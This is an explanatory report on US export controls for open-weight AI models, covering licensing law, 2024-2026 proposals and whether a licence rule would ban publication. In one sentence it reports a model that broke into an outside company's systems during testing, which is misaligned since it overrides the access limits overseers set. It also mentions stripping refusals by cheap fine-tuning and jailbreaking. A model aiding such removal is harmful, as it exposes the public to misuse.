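# Export restrictions on open-weight AI models: whether they amount to a ban on release, and whether they improve security

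## What open-weight models are and how US export controls work

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. Some US officials, legislators and analysts have proposed requiring developers to obtain an export licence for their most capable open-weight models. Critics reply that publishing a file on the internet exports it to everyone at once, so a licence requirement would end open release without explicitly banning it.

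### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the model's architecture and suitable computers can run the model.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access. Customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back, but they never see the weights. A model that people can use only through such a service is closed. If the developer instead posts the weights on a public site, the model is open. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes open from closed models by whether their weights are widely available. Under its definition, the developer need not release the training data or code, and may attach conditions on use. Open weights let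 a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and let a researcher keep a fixed version for replication after a commercial service would have retired it.

The drawback of releasing weights is that the developer loses control over them. If a US laboratory posts a weights file on a public site, five people in Canada, Germany, Brazil, China and Iran might download it within an hour. The laboratory can take the file down that afternoon, but it can't delete those five copies or stop people from passing them on. Restrictions on who may download the file don't help much either. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

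Nor does the laboratory see what the five do next. By default a developer observes nothing of how others run its open model, whether they use their own hardware, a rented general-purpose cloud or a company that specialises in hosting models. The last of these is a partial exception, since a specialised host knows which models it is running and could cooperate on monitoring. If the German user rents from such a host, someone is at least in a position to notice abuse. If the Iranian user runs the file on a machine at home, nobody is. (Downloading is also not the same as using. Large models need expertise and a good deal of computing power, which not all five will have.)

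Patching an open-weight model fails for the same reason. When a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model on its servers for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can post a corrected version and hope that people switch, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file. Safeguards trained into the model give little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get past them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, or by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around its refusals. Closed models can also be jailbroken, and fine-tuned where the developer allows it, but the developer can cut off the access of users who do this.

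### The licensing system

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of most American goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the regulations. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out the general prohibitions, a person may carry out a transaction without a licence unless the regulations require one.

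Whether an export needs a licence depends first on what the item is. It also depends on where the item is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019 edition). BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. A separate chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. An item can be subject to the regulations without appearing on the list, and most exports of such items need no licence.

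Model weights currently have no list entry of their own. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave them one, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the entry for weights.

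Suppose the laboratory had sent its file privately to five customers in the same five countries instead of publishing it. If the list had an entry for weights, the laboratory could need a licence to send the file to China, say, but not to Canada. Without an entry, no licence requirement based on the list would apply, but other prohibitions would. The laboratory may not knowingly send anything subject to the regulations to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use. Iran is also under embargo, which brings further restrictions. If the German customer forwards the file to someone in Iran, that is a re-export, a transfer of an American item from one foreign country to another, and US rules can require a licence for it even though no American takes part.

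The Chinese customer might be on the Entity List. The list covers foreign persons, companies and addresses that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, the bureau first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have widened since. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury generally decides who is listed. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and BIS's rule on the list bars exporters from using nearly all of the standing exceptions to licence requirements.

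Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen would count as an export to Canada. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports* page, the rule doesn't apply to US citizens, US permanent residents or certain protected individuals.

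The deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so its application to model weights depends on whether they count as object code. Harvard Law Review's June 2026 essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and the essay finds it a considerable stretch to call the exchange of prompts and answers with a hosted model a release. That reading seems right based on the text of the regulations, though Commerce has acted on a broader one.

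The most important instrument for sudden restrictions is the "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement without amending the control list or publishing anything. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to tell one company "individually by specific notice" that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In June 2026 Commerce sent a letter citing this section to Anthropic, an American AI developer, about two of its closed models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Washington had previously used export controls on the chips that train AI models, but never on a model itself.

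### The published exclusion

List entries, re-export rules, the Entity List and letters of this kind apply only to items that are subject to the regulations, and published technology and software are not. In the text current to August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

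The section gives five examples of how that can happen:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar gathering that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public";
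- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it become public if accepted.

Weights aren't among these examples, but the examples are only illustrations, and the fourth closely matches the laboratory's upload. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter here which of the two weights are.

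A developer that releases its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, plainly meets the condition about further dissemination. Some developers restrict who may use a model or how users may pass it on, and Kapoor and colleagues still count models with such use restrictions as open. A model could therefore be commonly called open-weight but arguably not count as published under the law. The rule's wording does not make clear how strict a licence term would have to be to have that effect.

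Whether a model's weights are published does not depend on how popular the model is. A closed model can have a hundred million users without its weights being published, and a file on a public site is published even if nobody has downloaded it yet. The Harvard Law Review essay paraphrases the exclusion as covering software that has been "widely disseminated", which is looser than the actual text.

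The file is not public until it is uploaded, so the upload itself might count as an export of controlled material. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an official set of questions and answers, once addressed this directly. Under it, the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", and a scientist needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal. The Code no longer contains that supplement, and section 734.7 has no equally direct sentence.

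Two kinds of material stay under control even after publication: certain encryption software, unless its source code meets further conditions, and any file posted online that is ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Neither exception covers model weights, but both show that BIS can remove a category of internet postings from the exclusion for published material. A control on open weights would probably need a similar exception.

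None of the five downloads currently needs a licence. The buyer on the Entity List may take the file, the German may forward it to Iran, and the laboratory's foreign engineer may download a copy at home. *Education and Research*, the University of Pittsburgh's guidance on export compliance, likewise says that even a person from an embargoed country may download public information from the university's website. But a separate prohibition in Part 736 bars Americans from knowingly supporting chemical or biological weapons work, or military intelligence in China and some other countries, even when the items involved are outside the regulations. An American who may lawfully post the file would therefore still need a licence to sign a contract to install it for a Chinese military intelligence unit.

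### Models sent out, models brought in, and chips

People use "export controls" to describe measures that have little in common. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reported that some administration officials had hinted at imminent "export controls and other restrictions" against open models from China. But nothing leaves the United States when an American downloads a Chinese model. A licence requirement for American exports would therefore not affect an American user's copy of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released under the MIT licence in June 2026. Putting Z.ai on the Entity List would restrict what others may send to Z.ai, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

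Stopping that requires an import-side restriction, which limits what a country's own residents may download, host or use from abroad. Proposals include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and imposing sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called "on the table", according to a Lawfare essay that September. These measures would rely on other legal powers. The sanctions statute has an exemption for "informational materials" that roughly parallels the published exclusion.

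Chip controls make up most of what the United States has done about AI exports, and BIS has tightened them since October 2022. The November 2026 rule extends them to remote use. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Brazil, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers that comes with reporting duties. The exclusion for published material does not cover hardware, so the Brazilian in the example may download the weights freely, but a Brazilian company that wants new chips to run them on has to wait for its supplier's licence.

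A chip seller can identify the buyer, but a laboratory that posts model weights publicly doesn't know who will receive them, and the licensing system depends on that information. This difference underlies Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once weights are public and that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. It also raises the question of whether any developer could satisfy a licence requirement and still publish, or whether such a rule would stop open release altogether.

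An export rule could well amount to a ban on release without making anyone safer. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours openness, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely decides who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The answer depends on how much a given release adds to the harm people could already do with other models and tools, and on how long anyone shut out by the rule would have to wait for a substitute.

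## Who has proposed restricting open-weight models, and how

No American law or rule has yet required a developer to get a licence before publishing an open-weight model. The proposals of 2024 and early 2025 were mainly about exports of American models, and the only one that became a rule did not restrict open weights. Since then, most of the attention in Washington has shifted to Chinese open-weight models entering the United States, which a licence requirement for American exports doesn't cover.

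### Bills and rules, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would have let BIS control certain advanced AI systems and Americans' activities related to them. Because the published exclusion doesn't shield Americans from rules about their conduct, BIS might have been able to stop them from uploading weights.

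McCaul justified the bill by saying that BIS could stop chips from reaching China but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to a statement quoted in WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he compared AI's potential to the Manhattan Project. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

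In *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the bill as a clarification of the export control framework. But Matthew Eitel, writing for the think tank CEPA, pointed out that the bill did not specify which models to restrict, and that existing rules could already block sales of models that help develop weapons. In July 2024, another part of the Commerce Department recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to do so later.

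The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a similar approach. BIS used its existing powers to require a licence for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that few if any models had then reached, but it excluded open weights. BIS said that the benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being, while open models remained less capable than the best closed ones. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a political reason, the backlash against California's SB 1047, a vetoed AI safety bill that would have covered open models.

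BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the bureau had not published a promised replacement by June 2026. The judgment behind the exclusion may now be out of date, because it rested partly on a gap in capability that House investigators say has closed in some areas.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much blunter restriction in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model. His decoupling bill, which Congress has not passed, would have banned exporting AI models to China and importing them from China, including open models. It remains the clearest American proposal to restrict open weights in both directions. The export ban would directly affect publication, because a file on a public site is available in China as well as everywhere else.

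The House Select Committee on China then investigated DeepSeek and found it highly likely that the company had built its model through unlawful distillation, by training it on the outputs of leading American models. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*, the committee recommended restricting exports of AI models to China and barring federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese ones. The export recommendation does little to address the finding, because a company can distil a closed model using answers from a hosted service, without obtaining the weights.

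### Kimi K3 and the measures of 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The argument over what to do about Kimi K3 began before then, when Americans could use the model but not download it, and continued into the autumn.

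Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denies. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios wrote in posts that legitimate distillation is vital to open innovation, but objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened firms that engage in such copying with sanctions and Entity List designations.

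Few of the ideas were new. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several such measures in 2025, and that colleagues who opposed regulation had blocked them all. By July 2026, some of those opponents had left government. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other ideas from that month, including an emergency declaration under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions law.

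| Measure | What it would do | Direction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Require a licence to send controlled American items to named Chinese laboratories | Outbound | Commerce considered it in 2025; no new listing over distillation followed the July threats |
| Emergency declaration under IEEPA | Restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models | Import-side | The president has not made one |
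| Order on hosting | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Import-side | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Use Commerce's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Import-side | Commerce circulated drafts in 2025, then dropped them |
| Agency warnings | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | Import-side, advisory only | Officials dropped a 2025 plan; three agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026 |
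| Procurement limits | Keep Chinese models out of government systems | Import-side, government only | Partly in use |
| Disclosure duty | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Import-side | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Entity List threat attracted the most attention. According to Axios, a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM models. A listing might still deter companies from using a model, which may be what some officials intend. One of Axios' sources described a slower campaign built on procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users.

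By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. On July 24 Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had listed none over distillation. He described a looser mix of procurement bans, technical defences by American laboratories and support for American open models.

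### The case for restriction

Proponents start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. A government that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has a reason to wait, since a mistaken release is permanent and a mistaken delay only postpones the benefits by some months. Even the industry, in its joint statement defending open weights, concedes that developers lose control of them and that modified versions are hard to trace. In a November 2026 joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars.

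McCaul worried that China's armed forces and surveillance agencies would use such a model. That worry was reasonable in 2024, when American companies released many of the best open models, but it is a weaker argument for restricting American releases now that China leads in open-weight development. Just Security's earlier essay argues that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models of its own, whereas small and non-state groups depend more on what others publish.

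Misuse by small groups is therefore the better argument. The House committees cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That model had been deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also describe an attack on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. If open models trail the most dangerous closed ones by five months, defenders have about that long to prepare, and the gap could shrink.

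Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a separate concern that supports only import-side measures. The House chairmen compare open-weight models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radios, because developers adapt and rename them and build them into other products. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, also argues that wide adoption of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security vulnerabilities, even if Beijing does nothing.

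The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if relations with China worsen, and Beijing can withhold only later versions. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees questioned, says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. That addresses the risk of data flowing to China, but it would not remove a weakness hidden in the weights.

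Finally, some officials want to punish distillation. A Chinese laboratory that copies an American model and gives the result away undercuts the company that paid for the research, and the threat of a listing or sanctions might deter other laboratories from doing the same. Just Security objects that this uses national security powers to settle a commercial grievance. A company with evidence of theft can go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market. That route is slower, but it requires the company to prove its case and could spare open models developed without theft.

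### The replies, and who makes them

Startups responded first. On July 22, the accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter as part of a campaign by the newly formed Little Tech Association. JP Schnapper-Casteras, in an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models to power their products. They wrote that denying startups models that the rest of the world can use would "function as a tax on intelligence", since foreign competitors would keep access. They called for continued access to open models already available worldwide, with "proportionate safeguards".

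Larger companies followed two days later with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By August 2 there were 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, prevent customers from being locked into one provider and let more people find flaws. They add that outsiders can't detect every failure in a closed model, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with distillation. The letter doesn't mention China, which made it easier to sign but left the question then before the administration largely unanswered, since officials were already saying that they liked open models and objected to Chinese ones.

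Willison thought the signatories' fear of restrictions was reasonable because a Commerce Department letter in June had led Anthropic to disable Fable and another model for all its customers.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on July 27 denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not prevent misuse, because the people likely to carry out a cyber or biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it also would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government could build a more powerful model than any American one, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale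 distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He also disputed the joint statement's claim about defenders. In biology, he argued, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release. His objection seems fair. The signatories rely on the record of open-source software, where a defender can often patch a flaw soon after someone finds it, but there is no equivalent patch to protect people from a new pathogen.

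Just Security's July essay describes Anthropic's demands as an indirect way of eliminating its main open competitors, in which Washington would allow American and European open models but use unproven allegations of distillation to keep Chinese ones out. This goes further than what Amodei wrote. He asked for measures to deter distillation without naming any, and some, such as a measure against fraudulent accounts, would not affect published models. But the suspicion has some basis, because officials were discussing sanctions and listings that same week.

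Mandatory testing comes closer to a ban, at least for the most capable models. Suppose a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous knowledge and the same trained refusals. Both will pass if the tester leaves the refusals in place, but the open one will fail if the tester assumes that someone will remove them. If models that fail can't be released, testing on that assumption prevents open release above that level of capability. Amodei says that tests should decide whether open models are riskier, and points to research on training methods that might make them safer. He does not say whether the tester should examine a model with its refusals in place or removed.

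An essay in Just Security proposes nearly the same policy, under which all models, including Chinese open ones, could enter the American market only after passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy accepts that reviews have force only if the government bans models that fail. He thinks such a ban could work, because most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on large American clouds, and US law can reach both. He concedes that it can't reach offshore hosts, and looks to cooperation with China for those.

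Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A rule aimed at platforms would probably cover the next popular release but miss much of what companies have already built.

All of these parties stand to gain from the policy they prefer. Nvidia sells processors, and The State of AI observes that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more processors than a handful of closed providers would. Microsoft sells closed models and hosts open ones. The startups want cheap inputs, and DoorDash, which signed the joint statement, was a subject of the House investigation for using Kimi. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers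 to cheap Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios' sources said that the laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models, and OpenAI later signed the statement defending open weights.

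These interests make both the number of signatures and a laboratory's warnings about its rivals weak evidence about security, though they don't show who is right. Amodei's argument against a ban deserves some extra weight because a ban would have helped his company.

### From the August exclusion to December 2026

At the start of August, the administration completed a framework under which companies may voluntarily submit advanced closed models for government review before release. The framework does not cover open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the unpublished text rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption more narrowly, as applying to open models made by US companies. The difference matters little in practice,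 because Chinese laboratories had little reason to volunteer their models. MacCarthy credits the exclusion partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and thinks the campaign went too far, because it set out to prevent a ban and ended up exempting open models from review. The exempt models include one that Meta planned to release, a successor to a closed model that had broken into an outside company's systems during testing.

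Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Congress has been similarly reluctant to restrict open models as such. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Most of the House committees' recommendations in November were about building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, sharing threat information and penalising illicit distillation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the committees' chairmen also asked the president to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and have agencies use their products.

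The executive branch was moving cautiously too. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story of November 20, reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models. Even a government-wide procurement ban might have been awkward to enforce, because a federal website had recently used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. The export rule that BIS (2026) issued that month dealt with chips and remote computing.

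In early December 2026, an American developer could publish open weights without a licence, and an American company could download Chinese ones. A Senate draft from September, which had not become law, might affect publication more directly than any of the measures aimed at China. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models it considered unsafe. A power to block a release would presumably apply before the upload, so it would not depend on who downloads the file or where they live.

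## Why an export licence requirement stops public release

Critics who call an export licence requirement a ban on open-weight models rely on a short argument:

1. Posting weights on a public site makes them available in every country, and to every foreign national at home.
2. An export licence authorises exports to particular destinations or recipients.
3. A public download page can't verify who is downloading, and can't stop people from passing the file on.
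4. So a developer can comply with a licence requirement only by not publishing.

The argument holds for the kind of licence that BIS normally issues for sensitive technology, but BIS could instead authorise publication without asking who will download the file. The United States has tried both approaches with files on the internet. Its rules almost completely ban posting files for 3D-printed guns, but since 2000 they have let people post encryption source code with few conditions.

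### Whether the premises hold

A public file can reach every country, but it is less clear that posting one is legally an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so a laboratory that uploads weights to a server in Virginia may not have exported anything until someone in Brazil starts a download. For encryption software, BIS addressed this in *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*. Under that rule, making the software available to people abroad is itself an export, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. A rule on weights could use the same wording to cover posting them.

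The Diffusion Rule shows how BIS would ordinarily license weights. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, exporters of the closed weights it covered would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 foreign destinations, including Canada and Germany, and presumed denial for the rest. A laboratory could have expected permission to send its file to the people in Canada and Germany, but not to those in Brazil, China or Iran. If BIS had applied the same policy to public posting, the laboratory would have needed approval for all five at once, so an unacceptable destination would have blocked the release to everyone.

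But BIS doesn't have to decide by destination. The regulations contain licence exceptions, which let anyone who meets the conditions export without applying for a licence, and some of these exceptions don't specify a recipient.

A download page can guess a visitor's location from their internet address, but the visitor can disguise that address, and it doesn't reveal nationality. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 even Anthropic, which had accounts for its customers, could not verify their nationalities in real time and withdrew two hosted models worldwide.

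Re-sharing is harder to deal with, because checks at the point of download don't touch it. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, an American group that had posted plans for a printable gun, to submit them for review under the arms export rules. The group took the plans down, but The Washington Times (2013) reported that they were still available elsewhere, including on Pirate Bay and other sites based outside the United States. (The group's founder later set up a site that vetted users before they could download gun files. He conceded that a vetted user could still share them.)

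How much either problem matters depends on how much leakage the government will accept. In the *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), the Commerce Department acknowledged that companies sold some encryption products through so many channels that nobody could, in practice, control who got them. It responded by creating a "retail" category with looser rules.

BIS took the opposite approach to gun files, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). Anyone who wants to post a file that is ready to print a gun needs a licence, and BIS presumes that posting releases the file to the whole world. The person posting can rebut that presumption only with positive knowledge that every downloader is in the United States or Canada and is a national of one of the two. No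 licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial, its strictest. Being able to apply for a licence therefore makes almost no difference, and in practice the only way to comply is not to post the file.

### The published exclusion and its circularity

The published exclusion also limits a licence requirement for weights, because it exempts material that has been made public. A developer that needs a licence to send weights to one company in Brazil could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing them.

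The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. The owner of a closed model above the rule's threshold would therefore have needed permission to share the weights with a single foreign partner, but not to post them publicly. A rule meant to restrict open weights would have to apply to the act of publishing them.

One way is to narrow the exclusion. When the Bureau of Industry and Security did this for gun files in 2020, it cited national security and foreign policy interests, and added that "communication of ideas regarding such software or technology is freely permitted". A court order delayed the change until May 2021, when an appeals court lifted the order (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). The licence requirement then covered old posts, new posts and copies that other people had reposted. A similar rule for weights could oblige American companies to take down models they had released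 years before, but it would not remove the copies already abroad.

The other way is to act before the weights are published, when the exclusion doesn't yet apply. BIS could send a laboratory an "is informed" letter saying it needs a licence to export a particular model. The laboratory might reply that uploading the file takes it outside the regulations, and the current text doesn't settle whether it does. It could also raise free speech objections. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

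The exclusion could also discourage developers from checking who downloads their weights. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guidance page for its researchers, describes a qualifying website as one the public can reach "with no access controls". On that reading, a laboratory that verifies identities before allowing downloads may lose an exclusion it would keep if it didn't check. This matters little today, because weights have no entry on the control list. If BIS added an entry and left the exclusion unchanged, checking identities would become a legal risk, and laboratories would have a reason to stop.

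### Six possible rules

**A compute threshold.** If a licence requirement applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS offered no way to license publication, it would ban the release of models above that threshold and leave smaller ones unaffected. It would cover more models as training runs got larger, unless BIS kept raising the threshold. Its reach would also depend on which training counted. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the Diffusion Rule counted later training, including fine-tuning, towards the total. If a rule on open weights did the same, a student who fine-tuned a covered model on a handful of examples would have made another covered model.

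Exempting small modifications would create a different gap. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples, costing under 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. He criticises the European Union's guidelines for placing duties only on people who make significant modifications, since the most dangerous changes need hardly any computing power.

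Whether a download gate with identity checks amounts to a ban depends on what the gate has to establish. For some encryption products, section 734.17 calls for the site to check that the requesting system doesn't have a foreign government's internet address, tell the recipient that export controls apply, and get an electronic acknowledgement that the software is not for a government user. A weights page could do all of that with a short script and a tick box. These checks would inconvenience users and stop only people who admit to working for a government.

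Requiring developers to verify each user's nationality and prevent onward sharing is much closer to a ban. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to run know-your-customer checks like those banks use, which would destroy the core of open access. That seems right for open-weight release as defined here, because the file would no longer be available for anyone to download. Developers could still distribute it to vetted users, and some research would survive.

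**A general licence for worldwide publication after testing** would not ban any model that passes. Encryption offers a partial precedent. Under the 2000 policy, an academic could post source code to the whole world without prior review if they notified the government at the same time and didn't charge royalties on products built with it. They didn't have to screen downloaders. But that policy required no test, and it could be that no capable model would pass a test for open weights, especially if the tester assumes that users will remove the model's refusals.

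A fixed delay postpones release but doesn't ban it, as long as the waiting period ends automatically. If officials can pause the waiting period whenever they like, the delay is really a licence requirement. In 2000, companies exporting certain encryption toolkits to non-government customers outside the EU and a few other countries had to file a request and wait 30 days. They could then go ahead unless the Commerce Department told them otherwise. Many developers could probably accept a month's delay. Moonshot waited eleven days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights. A year's delay would be harder to accept, because competitors would probably have released something better by then.

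**A denial list covering only embargoed states.** This rule, which looks like the mildest of the six, could be anything from a formality to a total ban, depending on what the developer is taken to know. According to the *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, posting public source code did not establish knowledge of a prohibited export, even though people in seven states that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism could download it. A licence was required only for a knowing transfer, such as emailing the code to someone in Sudan. If BIS treated weights the same way, the person in Iran could still download the file and the laboratory would have broken no rule. If BIS instead presumed a worldwide release, as it does for gun files, every public posting would be an export to Iran and the developer could not publish at all.

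A rule on Chinese models used by Americans would not stop anyone from releasing a model. Export controls don't cover downloads from abroad, and Just Security calls using them on imports a "puzzling idea". The government could still use other powers to ban Americans from using the models. Such a rule might overlap with an export licence requirement when an American startup improves a Chinese model and posts the result. The startup would be sending the model abroad, so if BIS had narrowed the exclusion, it would presumably need a licence like any other American developer.

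### If a licence can authorise publication

Supporters of licensing can correctly reply that the law lets BIS license the posting itself. The rules for gun files allow for such a licence, although BIS has a policy of refusing it. Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban would then depend on how often BIS grants licences, how long it takes to decide, and what it considers.

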